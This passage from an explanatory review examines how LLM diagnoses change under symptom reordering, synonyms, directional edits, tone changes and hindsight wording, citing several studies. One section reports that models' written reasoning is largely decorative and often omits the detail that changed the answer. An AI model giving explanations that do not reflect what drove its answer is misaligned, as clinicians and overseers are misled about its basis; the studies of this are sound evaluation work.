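When two diagnoses score close together, ranking them reliably requires averaging over more symptom orders. Suppose heart attack leads embolism by 0.10 on average over all orders, with a standard deviation of 0.20. If the variation is roughly normal, a single random order puts embolism first 31% of the time. An average over four orders does so 16% of the time, and an average over sixteen, 2%.

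Software can also average a model's predictions over different wordings and orders of the answer options. Averaging over all 96 versions of the example patient would protect against both reordering and synonym substitution, but only for the synonyms on the list. Ness and colleagues recommend averaging over random orders of the answer options when estimating the probability of a correct answer.

Sorting the findings into a fixed order before a single run also makes the output exactly invariant to reordering, and it takes much less computation than running the model on many orders. If the sorting is alphabetical, though, changing "breathlessness" to "dyspnea" could move the finding to another place in the list. Sorting by concept code avoids this if the findings are linked to the correct codes. A fixed order may also suit some diseases better than others, as happened in the experiment by Hager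 and colleagues.

Neither averaging nor sorting can correct a mistake that the model makes regardless of symptom order. Both also discard meaningful sequences, such as pain before vomiting in appendicitis, unless the software keeps those symptoms together as one finding or attaches a time to each.

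## What a stable ranking leaves untested

A program that answers "influenza" for every patient has a flip rate of zero. Its low accuracy would reveal the fault, but milder versions are harder to spot, because a model can be stable simply by ignoring part of the text.

Suppose two models diagnose the same 200 patients, and a tester then reorders the findings. These counts are invented:

| | Model A, right at first | Model A, wrong at first | Model B, right at first | Model B, wrong at first |
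|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer after reordering | 120 | 60 | 150 | 14 |
| Different answer | 10 | 10 | 20 | 16 |

Model B diagnoses about 85% of the original cases correctly and model A only about 65%, even though A looks more robust, with a flip rate of 10% against B's 18%. B also gives the correct diagnosis in both orders to 30 more patients than A does. The most worrying figure in the table is the 60 cases that A gets wrong in both orders. If a doctor reorders the symptoms in one of those cases as a check, A repeats its wrong answer, and the doctor may trust it more.

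Reporting accuracy beside the flip rate exposes those 60 cases, but only a directional test can show whether a model's answer would change if the patient had a different illness. A model that answers "heart attack" for every middle-aged patient with chest pain would diagnose the 58-year-old correctly in any symptom order, but would miss an embolism in a similar patient.

### Cases in which the answer should change

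Yan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Sensitivity Evaluation Framework for Clinical Diagnosis*, ran directional tests on a large scale. They took 4,603 MedQA questions that ask for a patient's most likely diagnosis, and changed or removed the sex, the age, a symptom or a test result. A changed symptom went from present to absent or the reverse, and a changed age moved by 20%. Four physicians and experts then helped to mark the correct answer to each edited question, which was sometimes the original answer and sometimes a new one. These are the results for changed symptoms:

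| Model | Accuracy on all original questions | Answer should stay: change in accuracy (points) | Answer should change: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 79.0% | +1.9 | 3.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 65.4% | −1.4 | 0.9% |
| Gemini Pro | 64.4% | −4.7 | 1.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.4% | −0.2 | 0.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 24.7% | −5.9 | 0.03% |

GPT-3.5 was the most stable model when the symptom should not have mattered, but it got about 3 of 2,921 questions right when the symptom should have mattered. At least for symptoms, its stability seems to reflect insensitivity to them more than robustness.

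Across all eight kinds of edit, GPT-4 Turbo did best, with 345 correct answers to the 6,528 questions whose answer had changed (5.3%). More than a third of these correct answers came from swapping the patient's sex, which can create an impossible patient, such as a 14-year-old boy with irregular periods. In those cases, the correct answer was an extra option stating that the question contained inconsistencies. Without the sex swaps, its accuracy was 3.6%.

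These scores are below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options, so the models must have been drawn to particular wrong answers, most likely the original diagnosis. However, Yan and colleagues report only how often the answer was right, not how often it stayed the same. The extra options may also have lowered the scores. When no listed diagnosis fitted the edited patient, the correct answer was "None of the above", and a model might notice the changed symptom but still choose a named disease.

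The answer key is also open to doubt. The reviewers judged that reversing a symptom changed the correct answer in 84% of the questions, which is high because exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, two clinicians reviewed 197 edited exam questions, and in none did both find that the answer had clearly changed. The comparison is rough, because about a quarter of those edits only added an irrelevant sentence, and an answer can be defensible without being the best. But the gap is wide enough that Yan and colleagues probably counted some reasonable answers as failures.

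All five models are from early 2024 or before, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on the leading models of 2026. *MamaBench* (2026), a newer set of paired cases in maternal and child health, at least offers a sharper definition of the failure. Each pair consists of a base case and a version with the smallest edit that changes the correct diagnosis, such as a different symptom, risk factor or time course. Clinicians reviewed the pairs. A model shows "diagnostic fixation" if

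f(x_b) = y_b and f(x_c) = y_b, although y_c ≠ y_b,

where x_b and x_c are the base and changed cases and y_b and y_c their correct diagnoses. This counts only answers that stayed put, so a model that moves from one wrong diagnosis to another doesn't qualify. A model has to get the base case right to show fixation at all, so a rate calculated over every pair would flatter weak models. Dividing by the number of base cases the model got right avoids this.

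*Beyond Accuracy: Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) tested whether six models could make a small, plausible change to a case so that a specified different answer became correct. They succeeded in 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%). In 57.3% of the failures the change was plausible but too weak to alter the answer, and in 26.0% the model changed more than it needed to. This is only indirect evidence about diagnosis, since writing a case is a different skill, but it suggests that these models often misjudge how much a patient's findings must change before the diagnosis does.

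### Edits to the written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A doctor might hope this reasoning shows whether a stable diagnosis rests on the patient's findings. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* examined this with 30 edits and 14 models, from open models with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. Seventeen of the edits alter the written reasoning and have the model continue from there, and the other thirteen alter the question.

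The edits to the reasoning draw on two lists of synonyms, but the lists contain no medical terms, only swaps such as "therefore" for "hence" or "calculate" for "work out". Other edits cut the reasoning short, delete a step, swap two steps, change a number or insert an irrelevant remark. Averaged over five such edits, accuracy moved by no more than 1.6 percentage points for 11 of the 14 models. Asking for reasoning didn't improve accuracy either. For nine open models, the median difference from answering directly was −0.4 points. The researchers conclude that the written reasoning is largely decorative, meaning that it doesn't drive the final answer.

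Here too, accuracy stayed level even though some answers changed. Cutting the reasoning short changed 11–30% of the answers of the five general-purpose open models, while inserting an irrelevant remark changed 1–16%. In each model, the cut changed more answers than the remark did, by 8 to 17 percentage points. So the reasoning did affect some answers, but some must have gone from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Even swapping everyday words changed 23% of Mistral-7B's answers, though almost none of Qwen2.5-14B's. An unchanged answer is also weak evidence that a model ignored its reasoning, because the model could work out the answer again from the question, which was still in the input.

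For the edits to the question, the researchers checked whether the new reasoning mentioned the new detail and whether the answer changed. The table covers 10,615 edits to age, sex, severity or the presence of a finding, in 11 open models:

| | Answer stayed | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning doesn't mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The paper's main result is the 72.9%. In one example, the researchers changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic form. Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and again chose the drug acetazolamide. Its reasoning was clearly wrong, because the question was no longer about the acute form.

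Reasoning that omits an edited detail is harder to interpret than reasoning that misstates it. Two clinicians reviewed 197 questions, and for 98.5% of them neither saw a clear change in the correct answer, so keeping the original answer was usually acceptable. Reasoning can also omit the patient's age because age doesn't affect the answer. To interpret the 72.9%, a reader would need to know how often the original reasoning mentioned the original detail. The stricter clinician also called 27% of the edited questions invalid, while the more lenient one called 6% invalid.

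The 16.6% may matter more to a doctor who relies on the explanation. When the answer changed, the reasoning did not mention the new detail about 85% of the time, so a reader could not have learned from it what changed the answer.

The study also combines both kinds of test in one score,

S = ½ F_D + ½ (1 − F_P),

where F_D is the flip rate after edits that change clinical content or damage the reasoning, and F_P is the flip rate after edits that should be harmless. The influenza program never flips and scores 0.5. A program that flips after every edit also scores 0.5, and one that flips only when it should scores 1. All 14 models averaged between 0.50 and 0.54. This would be a damning result if the edits had changed the correct answers. Since most of the edits to the questions apparently didn't, a perfect model would rarely flip on them either. Without a clinician's confirmation that the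 answer should change, a low flip rate on these edits is no sign of insensitivity.

### Evidence behind an unchanged diagnosis

Reordering and synonym substitution leave every finding in the text, so they can't show which findings the model depends on. If the words "no recent travel" tip a model towards asthma, every reordered version still contains them. Liao and colleagues therefore removed findings. For each of 500 DDXPlus patients, they selected eight findings, gave five open models every combination of them, and recorded the margin of a diagnosis over the closest alternative for each combination.

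From these margins they calculated interactions, which measure how much findings contribute jointly beyond their separate effects. For two findings a and b,

I(a, b) = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither),

where v is the margin when the model sees only the findings in brackets. Suppose the margin for heart attack is −1.0 with neither finding, 1.5 with chest pain, −0.5 with sweating and 3.0 with both. The interaction is 3.0 − 1.5 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 1.0, so the pair adds 1.0 more than the two findings do separately.

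The clearest example of a change hidden by a stable ranking involves myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. Some of the patient descriptions mention a family history of the disease by name. Removing this line lowered the margin for myasthenia gravis by 9.50 in Qwen2.5-7B but left it in first place. Liao and colleagues use a logarithmic scale, so the diagnosis fell by a factor of about 13,000 relative to its closest rival. In BioMistral-7B, the margin fell by only 6.13, but the top diagnosis changed. A tester who counted only changes in the top diagnosis would record the one in BioMistral and miss the larger shift in Qwen's scores.

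Family history is relevant to this disease, so some fall is correct. But a line that names the disease may outweigh the symptoms, and a model that depends on that line could do badly with patients who have no affected relatives.

Most of the interactions made clinical sense. Five medically trained reviewers examined 130 strong ones and judged 111 valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. All 11 involved absent findings or fields unrelated to the diagnosis, such as "no recent travel" raising support for an asthma attack. The sample was chosen to include many suspicious interactions, so 11 in 130 is not an estimate of how common invalid ones are. According to the automatic labels, misuse of absent findings made up 1.2–3.0% of each model's total interaction strength.

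Deleting text can itself cause odd effects. When the researchers replaced findings with a "not specified" statement instead of deleting them, the number of suspicious interactions per patient fell from 1.38 to 0.15 for BioMistral, but only from 2.38 to 2.17 for Qwen. Most of BioMistral's apparent misuse therefore depended on how the researchers hid the findings.

### A diagnostic boundary borrowed from another model

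In *Embeddings to Diagnosis*, Vijayaraj (2025) looks for instability inside the model and claims that small edits push a note's internal representation across a diagnostic boundary while the text still looks much the same. If this is right, a model's answer could stay the same under such edits even when it is close to changing.

Language models wrote most of the notes from DDXPlus patients across seven diagnoses. Software then edited anywhere from none to all of the medical terms in these notes by masking them, negating them, substituting synonyms or changing numbers by 5–15%. ClinicalBERT turned each note into 768 numbers, and principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the notes differ most, reduced these to 30–40. A logistic regression learned to predict the diagnosis from 100 unedited notes, and the boundary is where its prediction switches.

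The decision boundary belongs to a small separate classifier, trained on about 14 notes per diagnosis, and not to any of the five models under test, which included GPT-4o-mini and MedGemma-27B. A crossing means that this classifier has changed its prediction. Vijayaraj acknowledges that the ClinicalBERT representations may not match those of the tested models.

The paper defines its "latent diagnosis flip rate" as the share of notes that cross the boundary, which must be zero for unedited notes. But its results table gives 91% for unedited notes, and the figure falls as the edits increase. The numbers make sense only as agreement between the small classifier and the language models, which is also how the paper's conclusion treats them. On that reading, agreement fell from 91% to 73% when the software replaced every term with a synonym, and to 35% when it masked every term. On 90 real hospital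 notes, the synonyms lowered agreement from 70% to 60%. These drops don't show whether the language model, the small classifier or both had changed their diagnosis.

With a quarter of the terms masked, the text similarity score stayed above 0.89 but diagnostic accuracy dropped, so an ordinary comparison of diagnoses would have caught the instability. Masking "chest pain" removes a fact, so the new diagnosis may have been reasonable. Two clinicians rated five unedited synthetic notes, but nobody asked them about the changed diagnoses, so the study can't show that a crossing affects patients.

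A fairer test would draw the boundary from the tested model's own internal states. The researcher would find notes that cross this boundary when reworded but keep the same diagnosis, then reword them again. If their diagnoses then changed more often than those of notes that had not crossed, a crossing would be a useful early warning that further rewording may change the diagnosis.

### Does only the output matter?

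A reasonable objection is that only the model's recommendation affects patients, since a correct diagnosis leads to the same treatment whatever the model relied on. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. On this view, decorative reasoning and boundary crossings interest only researchers.

The clinicians' judgments give this view some support, since many changed outputs seem to do little harm. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, one clinician judged 17% of 75 changed answers harmful and the other judged 33% harmful, and they agreed on harm in only 10 (13%).

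The objection holds for a single patient whose diagnosis is correct, but it is weaker when a hospital uses test results to predict how a model will perform on new patients. A model that relies on "no recent travel" can correctly diagnose every test patient who stayed at home, then misdiagnose the first one who has been abroad. Drug trials have the same limit, so a result in adults doesn't settle the dose for children.

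Researchers can measure whether knowing what a model relies on helps to predict its outputs, and Liao and colleagues provide some data. They removed suspicious findings and rescored the cases. Removing "no recent travel" caused a large change in 11.6% of the cases where it had shown a strong influence, compared with 5.6% of controls, so the signal was real but weak. Removing skin findings caused a large change in 29–32% of the cases where their influence had looked suspicious, and in 45% of those where they were clinically relevant. A strong influence therefore doesn't identify an error unless someone also judges whether the finding should matter.

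The objection also depends on what counts as output. Any reasoning the software displays is also output, and a doctor may act on it. The scores of lower-ranked diagnoses can also matter later in a conversation. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, misleading evidence raised the probability of a wrong diagnosis, and some of the increase remained after the models had received all the genuine findings. Stronger misleading evidence lowered final accuracy by up to 26.7 points.

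Testers can find many of these weaknesses without looking inside the model. Liao and colleagues, for example, used only the model's scores for the answer options. If a chatbot gives no scores, a tester can still change a decisive finding, have clinicians agree on the new diagnosis beforehand, and count how often the chatbot repeats the old one. Running this test on the same patients as the reordering and synonym tests would show whether the model whose answers change least after rewording also misses the most changes in the patient.

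## How test edits compare with what patients and clinicians write

Suppose the daughter of the 58-year-old man with chest pain describes his symptoms to a chatbot:

> my dad is 58 and he's felt sick all morning, he's out of breath and says there's a weight on his chest. he thinks it's indigestion. should we go to hospital?

The message now mentions nausea first, describes the "crushing chest pain" as a weight on the chest, and leaves out the sweating and the absence of fever. It also includes a new guess and a different question. If a model that ranked heart attack first now ranks acid reflux first, nobody can tell which change was responsible. Some change in the ranking might even be reasonable, because the message no longer mentions sweating.

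A controlled edit can show why a model's ranking changed. If the tester only moves nausea to the front, and the ranking changes more than it does in repeat runs, the order must be the cause. A developer needs to know the cause to fix the model, but a hospital choosing a chatbot needs to know how often two patients with the same illness would get different answers because they write differently.

The hospital can use a flip rate from controlled edits to answer its question only if the edits are about as common in the test as in real messages. In the earlier example, three of the 96 versions of the patient's description changed the diagnosis, but people don't use all 96 equally often. If a fifth of patients used one of those three wordings, they would all get the other diagnosis.

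### Rewriting patients' own questions

*Green Shielding* (Li, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) starts from real messages and proposes three criteria for realistic tests, called CUE: context (cases from real use), utility (measures that reflect what matters in the task) and elicitation (edits that resemble real variation in users' messages).

The medical data consisted of 2,697 questions that patients had sent to doctors on an online consultation site, all explicitly asking for a diagnosis. A language model rewrote each question as a short case description in the third person, without the emotion, irrelevant details or mixture of requests. A second check compared the clinical facts but allowed changes in wording and order. The rewrite therefore changes order, terms, tone and point of view at once.

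Five models answered both versions. To score the answers, three other language models drew up lists of plausible, highly likely and safety-critical diagnoses for each case, and kept a diagnosis if at least two of them agreed on it. The table shows the results for the patient's own text and then for the rewritten one:

| | Diagnoses listed | Share that were plausible | Highly likely diagnoses covered | Safety-critical diagnoses covered |
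|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4.5 → 3.8 | 84% → 87% | 64% → 51% | 33% → 27% |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.5 → 3.4 | 78% → 88% | 74% → 51% | 44% → 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.6 → 3.6 | 83% → 84% | 68% → 55% | 34% → 29% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4.6 → 3.5 | 84% → 87% | 66% → 50% | 33% → 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.7 → 3.6 | 81% → 83% | 65% → 47% | 27% → 25% |
| Doctors on the site (original text) | 2.2 | 83% | 41% | 17% |

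The rewritten questions produced shorter lists of diagnoses. A slightly higher share of those diagnoses were plausible, but the lists missed more of the likely and dangerous ones. Li and colleagues call this a trade-off and don't say that either version is better. They also note that the shorter lists look more like the doctors' answers.

The models may have listed fewer diagnoses because of the question they were asked, rather than the tone or wording of the cases. Every rewritten case ends with "What is the most likely diagnosis?", and the instructions for the rewrite prohibited asking for a list of possibilities. Patients often ask what a symptom could be, which invites several answers. A shorter list is an appropriate response to a question about the single most likely diagnosis. The change in question might also explain why the share of answers that admitted uncertainty fell from 59–95%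 to 14–23%.

Li and colleagues also neutralised parts of the message separately. Changing the content alone had little effect, while tidying the request or neutralising the tone had more. This is consistent with the question being important, but the effect of tone suggests it isn't the whole explanation. A fairer comparison would end both the patient's text and the rewritten version with the same question.

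The study doesn't report how often the first diagnosis changed, so its results can't be compared with a flip rate. The coverage figures are also approximate. Two clinicians reviewed the lists for 50 questions, and for 20% of the questions both found that the safety-critical list lacked at least one diagnosis. These omissions affect the comparison between the two versions less, because both used the same lists.

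### Tone, gender and blank spaces

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) made nine separate edits to patients' messages, each meant to preserve the clinical facts. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the language more uncertain or more colourful, added exclamation marks, typing errors or extra spaces, and changed the text to all lower or upper case. The messages came from 61 cancer cases written by GPT-4 and 147 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice.

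The researchers had four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, reply to the messages, and compared whether the replies told patients to manage the problem themselves, come in for a visit or use a clinical resource. They did not compare diagnosis rankings, so the study shows how wording affects the advice patients get, which can change even if the leading diagnosis doesn't.

All nine edits shifted the advice about self-management, by about 7–9% on average. Colourful language shifted it most, by 12.9 percentage points from the baseline, followed by uncertain language at 9.8. Swapping gender shifted this advice by 7.8 points and adding blank spaces by 6.4. Advice about visits generally changed less, by 0.9 points for blank spaces and 5.4 for colourful language.

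The blank spaces are the most useful comparison because they change no words and so add no information about the patient's sex or mood. Yet their effect was nearly as large as the effect of swapping the gender, so much of the gender result may be a general sensitivity to any change in the text. But the spaces led to about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients, which shows that an edit with no information about gender can still widen a gap between groups.

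The tone edits are harder to interpret. Llama 3 8B wrote them, and the colourful versions were longer than the originals, averaging 193 rather than 175 in length for the Reddit posts. Dramatic language can also change the apparent severity. "My chest is absolutely killing me" can suggest worse pain than "my chest hurts", so a model could reasonably respond with more urgency.

Some of the gender edits may also have changed a real risk factor. Gourabathina and colleagues excluded conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer, but one of their example posts is from a 55-year-old woman asking when an irregular heartbeat requires medicine to prevent a stroke. A widely used score for that decision has long counted female sex as a risk factor.

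### Missing facts and changed words

Real messages often leave out findings, and this needs separate treatment because a model can't use a symptom that nobody mentions. Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of change in a pilot study with GPT-4.1-mini. It answered 949 MedQA questions without seeing the options and got 59.9% right. These are the results after one edit to each question:

| Edit | Answers that switched between right and wrong | Accuracy after the edit |
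|---|---|---|
| Rewritten in the first person | 15.2% | 59.6% |
| Urgent, anxious sentence added | 13.6% | 58.7% |
| Test results and vital signs removed | 14.6% | 51.3% |
| Symptom history removed | 27.3% | 38.0% |

Rewriting in the first person changed almost the same share of answers as removing the test results, but only removing the results lowered accuracy much. We can calculate from the two columns that the first-person rewrite changed about 7.8% of answers from right to wrong and 7.5% from wrong to right. Removing the test results changed about 11.6% from right to wrong and 3.0% from wrong to right.

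Random sampling would also produce the even split. The model ran at temperature 0.7, and the results include no repeat-run baseline, so some or most of the 15.2% may be unrelated to the first person. The uneven split after the removal is much harder to explain by chance, but it isn't a robustness failure, since the model had less information.

In the largest study with real users, missing facts, changed wording and misunderstood answers occur together. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave them written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, to treat as their own. Participants had to name the conditions they considered relevant and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever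 source they would normally use.

When the models received the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly worse than the control group. Participants chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group, while the models alone did so in 56.3%.

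Patients' wording can explain at most part of the fall from 94.9% to 34.5%. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of the conversations, so roughly 26 of the 60 points were lost because the models did not name one. The other 34 were lost because participants left the condition out of their final answer, and a model that was perfectly robust to wording would not have recovered them.

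The conversations also suggest that missing information contributed to the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 opening messages gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. In seven of those 16 conversations, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. A model that asks better questions could improve the result without becoming less sensitive to synonyms.

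In the study, two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues call this an extreme case, and it doesn't show how often small changes in phrasing reverse the advice. Without repeat runs, the difference could also be due to random sampling.

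The study collected its data between August and October 2024, and newer models have since replaced the three it used. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit. One of the study's authors writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of triage with newer versions suggest the same problems remain. The percentages shouldn't be applied to current chatbots, but it is still important to distinguish what a user tells the model from what the model does with it.

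Simulated patients were a poor substitute for the participants. When GPT-4o played the patient, it identified relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, and its results in the ten scenarios showed no clear relationship to those of real users. The simulated patients were also too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. Robustness tests in which a language model writes the variants could have the same problem, because ten paraphrases from one model may vary much less than ten messages from ten people.

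### Less detail for a chatbot

People may also write differently when they think they are writing to a machine. According to the University of Würzburg, Moritz Reis and colleagues asked 500 people to write simulated reports of an unusual headache or flu-like symptoms. The participants believed that either a chatbot or a doctor would read them. Reports written for the supposed chatbot were less suitable for judging how urgently the patient needed care.

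They were also shorter, at about 228 characters compared with 255, according to Medical Dialogues' *Incomplete Symptom Reporting to AI May Affect Health Assessments, Study Suggests*. The difference is small, but 27 characters is enough for "no fever and no stiff neck", and those denied findings matter when a patient has a severe headache. The participants imagined their symptoms, so the study can't show how much a frightened patient would leave out.

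The result raises a problem for tests built on real messages if the writers were addressing someone other than a chatbot. The patients in Li and colleagues' data were writing to doctors, as were the Reddit users in *The Medium is the Message*. If people give chatbots less detail, both sets of messages may be more complete than what a chatbot receives.

### Using natural messages to find a cause

Testers can combine real messages with controlled edits. Bean and colleagues have published their data, which includes about 180 conversations with a model for each scenario. A tester could mark the findings in every opening message and compare only messages with the same findings. If the model's ranking of diagnoses differs between two such messages by more than it varies across repeat runs, the difference must come from order, wording, tone or other details that aren't findings. Pairs with different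 findings would show the effect of omissions.

To find the cause in a particular pair, the tester could turn one message into the other one step at a time. For the daughter's message, the tester might restore the sweating and the absence of fever, remove the guess about indigestion, change the final question, replace the lay terms and put the chest pain first. If heart attack returns to the top when the sweating is restored, leaving it out was probably the cause. The order of the steps can affect the result, so the tester should try several orders.

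This method is still limited because the participants had a written scenario in front of them and may have borrowed its words instead of choosing their own, as someone with real chest pain has to.

### Wording from after the diagnosis

Many benchmarks use discharge summaries, which doctors write when they already know what was wrong. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured how much easier this makes the diagnosis. For 1,053 emergency admissions in MIMIC, they reconstructed what staff knew when the patient arrived: sex, main complaint, vital signs and earlier medical history. They compared this reconstruction with the history in the discharge summary and with a shorter benchmark-style summary written by a language model.

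Four language models chose among 50 groups of diagnoses. On average, they were right 45.3% of the time with the discharge history, 39.7% with the benchmark-style summary and 25.4% with the reconstruction. When the researchers repeated the test on 1,091 other patients, the gaps were slightly smaller: accuracy with the reconstruction was 18.1 points lower than with the discharge history and 11.1 points lower than with the summary. Rewriting the reconstruction as a narrative raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, so the format explains little of the difference.

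Some of the gap comes from missing records rather than hindsight. MIMIC has no notes that emergency doctors wrote while taking the history, so the reconstruction lacks answers that a patient could have given at the bedside. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper bound on the effect of hindsight. In their invented example, a woman's complaint at arrival is "weakness", while the later summary mentions two days of black, tarry stools and daily ibuprofen. She might have said all of this at arrival, or the summary's writer might have selected these details because the doctors had since found a bleed.

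Deleting the names of diagnoses did not close the gap, because the symptom words carry much of the information. In a simple text classifier, "melena", the medical term for black stools containing digested blood, was one of the strongest predictors of gastrointestinal bleeding. It is also the sort of term a tester would replace in a synonym test.

A test that edits summaries written after the diagnosis was known could be too easy. If a summary contains several well-chosen clues, the classifier probably scores the correct diagnosis well above the others, and a single synonym is unlikely to change the ranking. The same synonym might reverse the ranking in text written when the patient arrived, where the gap between scores is probably smaller.

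It could also make the test too hard. A model may have learned that "melena" indicates bleeding but not that "black, tarry stools" does. Replacing "melena" with the plainer phrase would then flip the model's prediction, but most patients would never have written "melena". The flip would be evidence of a real weakness with doctors' notes, but little evidence of how a chatbot for the public would perform.

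Zhu and colleagues did not swap synonyms, so nobody knows which effect is larger. A direct test would make the same replacements in both versions of each admission and compare the flip rates, overall and for cases with similar margins. It could only replace terms that appear in both versions, and there may be few of these when the main complaint is a single word.

Exam questions probably have a stronger form of the same problem, because the writer starts with the answer and chooses findings that point to it. Many of the synonym and rewording tests in earlier sections used such questions, but their flip rates may still be useful for comparing models. In the audit, six models that could also order tests scored higher with the benchmark-style summaries, but their ranking by accuracy barely changed (Kendall's tau 0.87). A ranking by flip rate might be less stable, since a model that depends heavily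 on words such as "melena" would score higher with the summaries but change its answers more often when a tester replaced those words.
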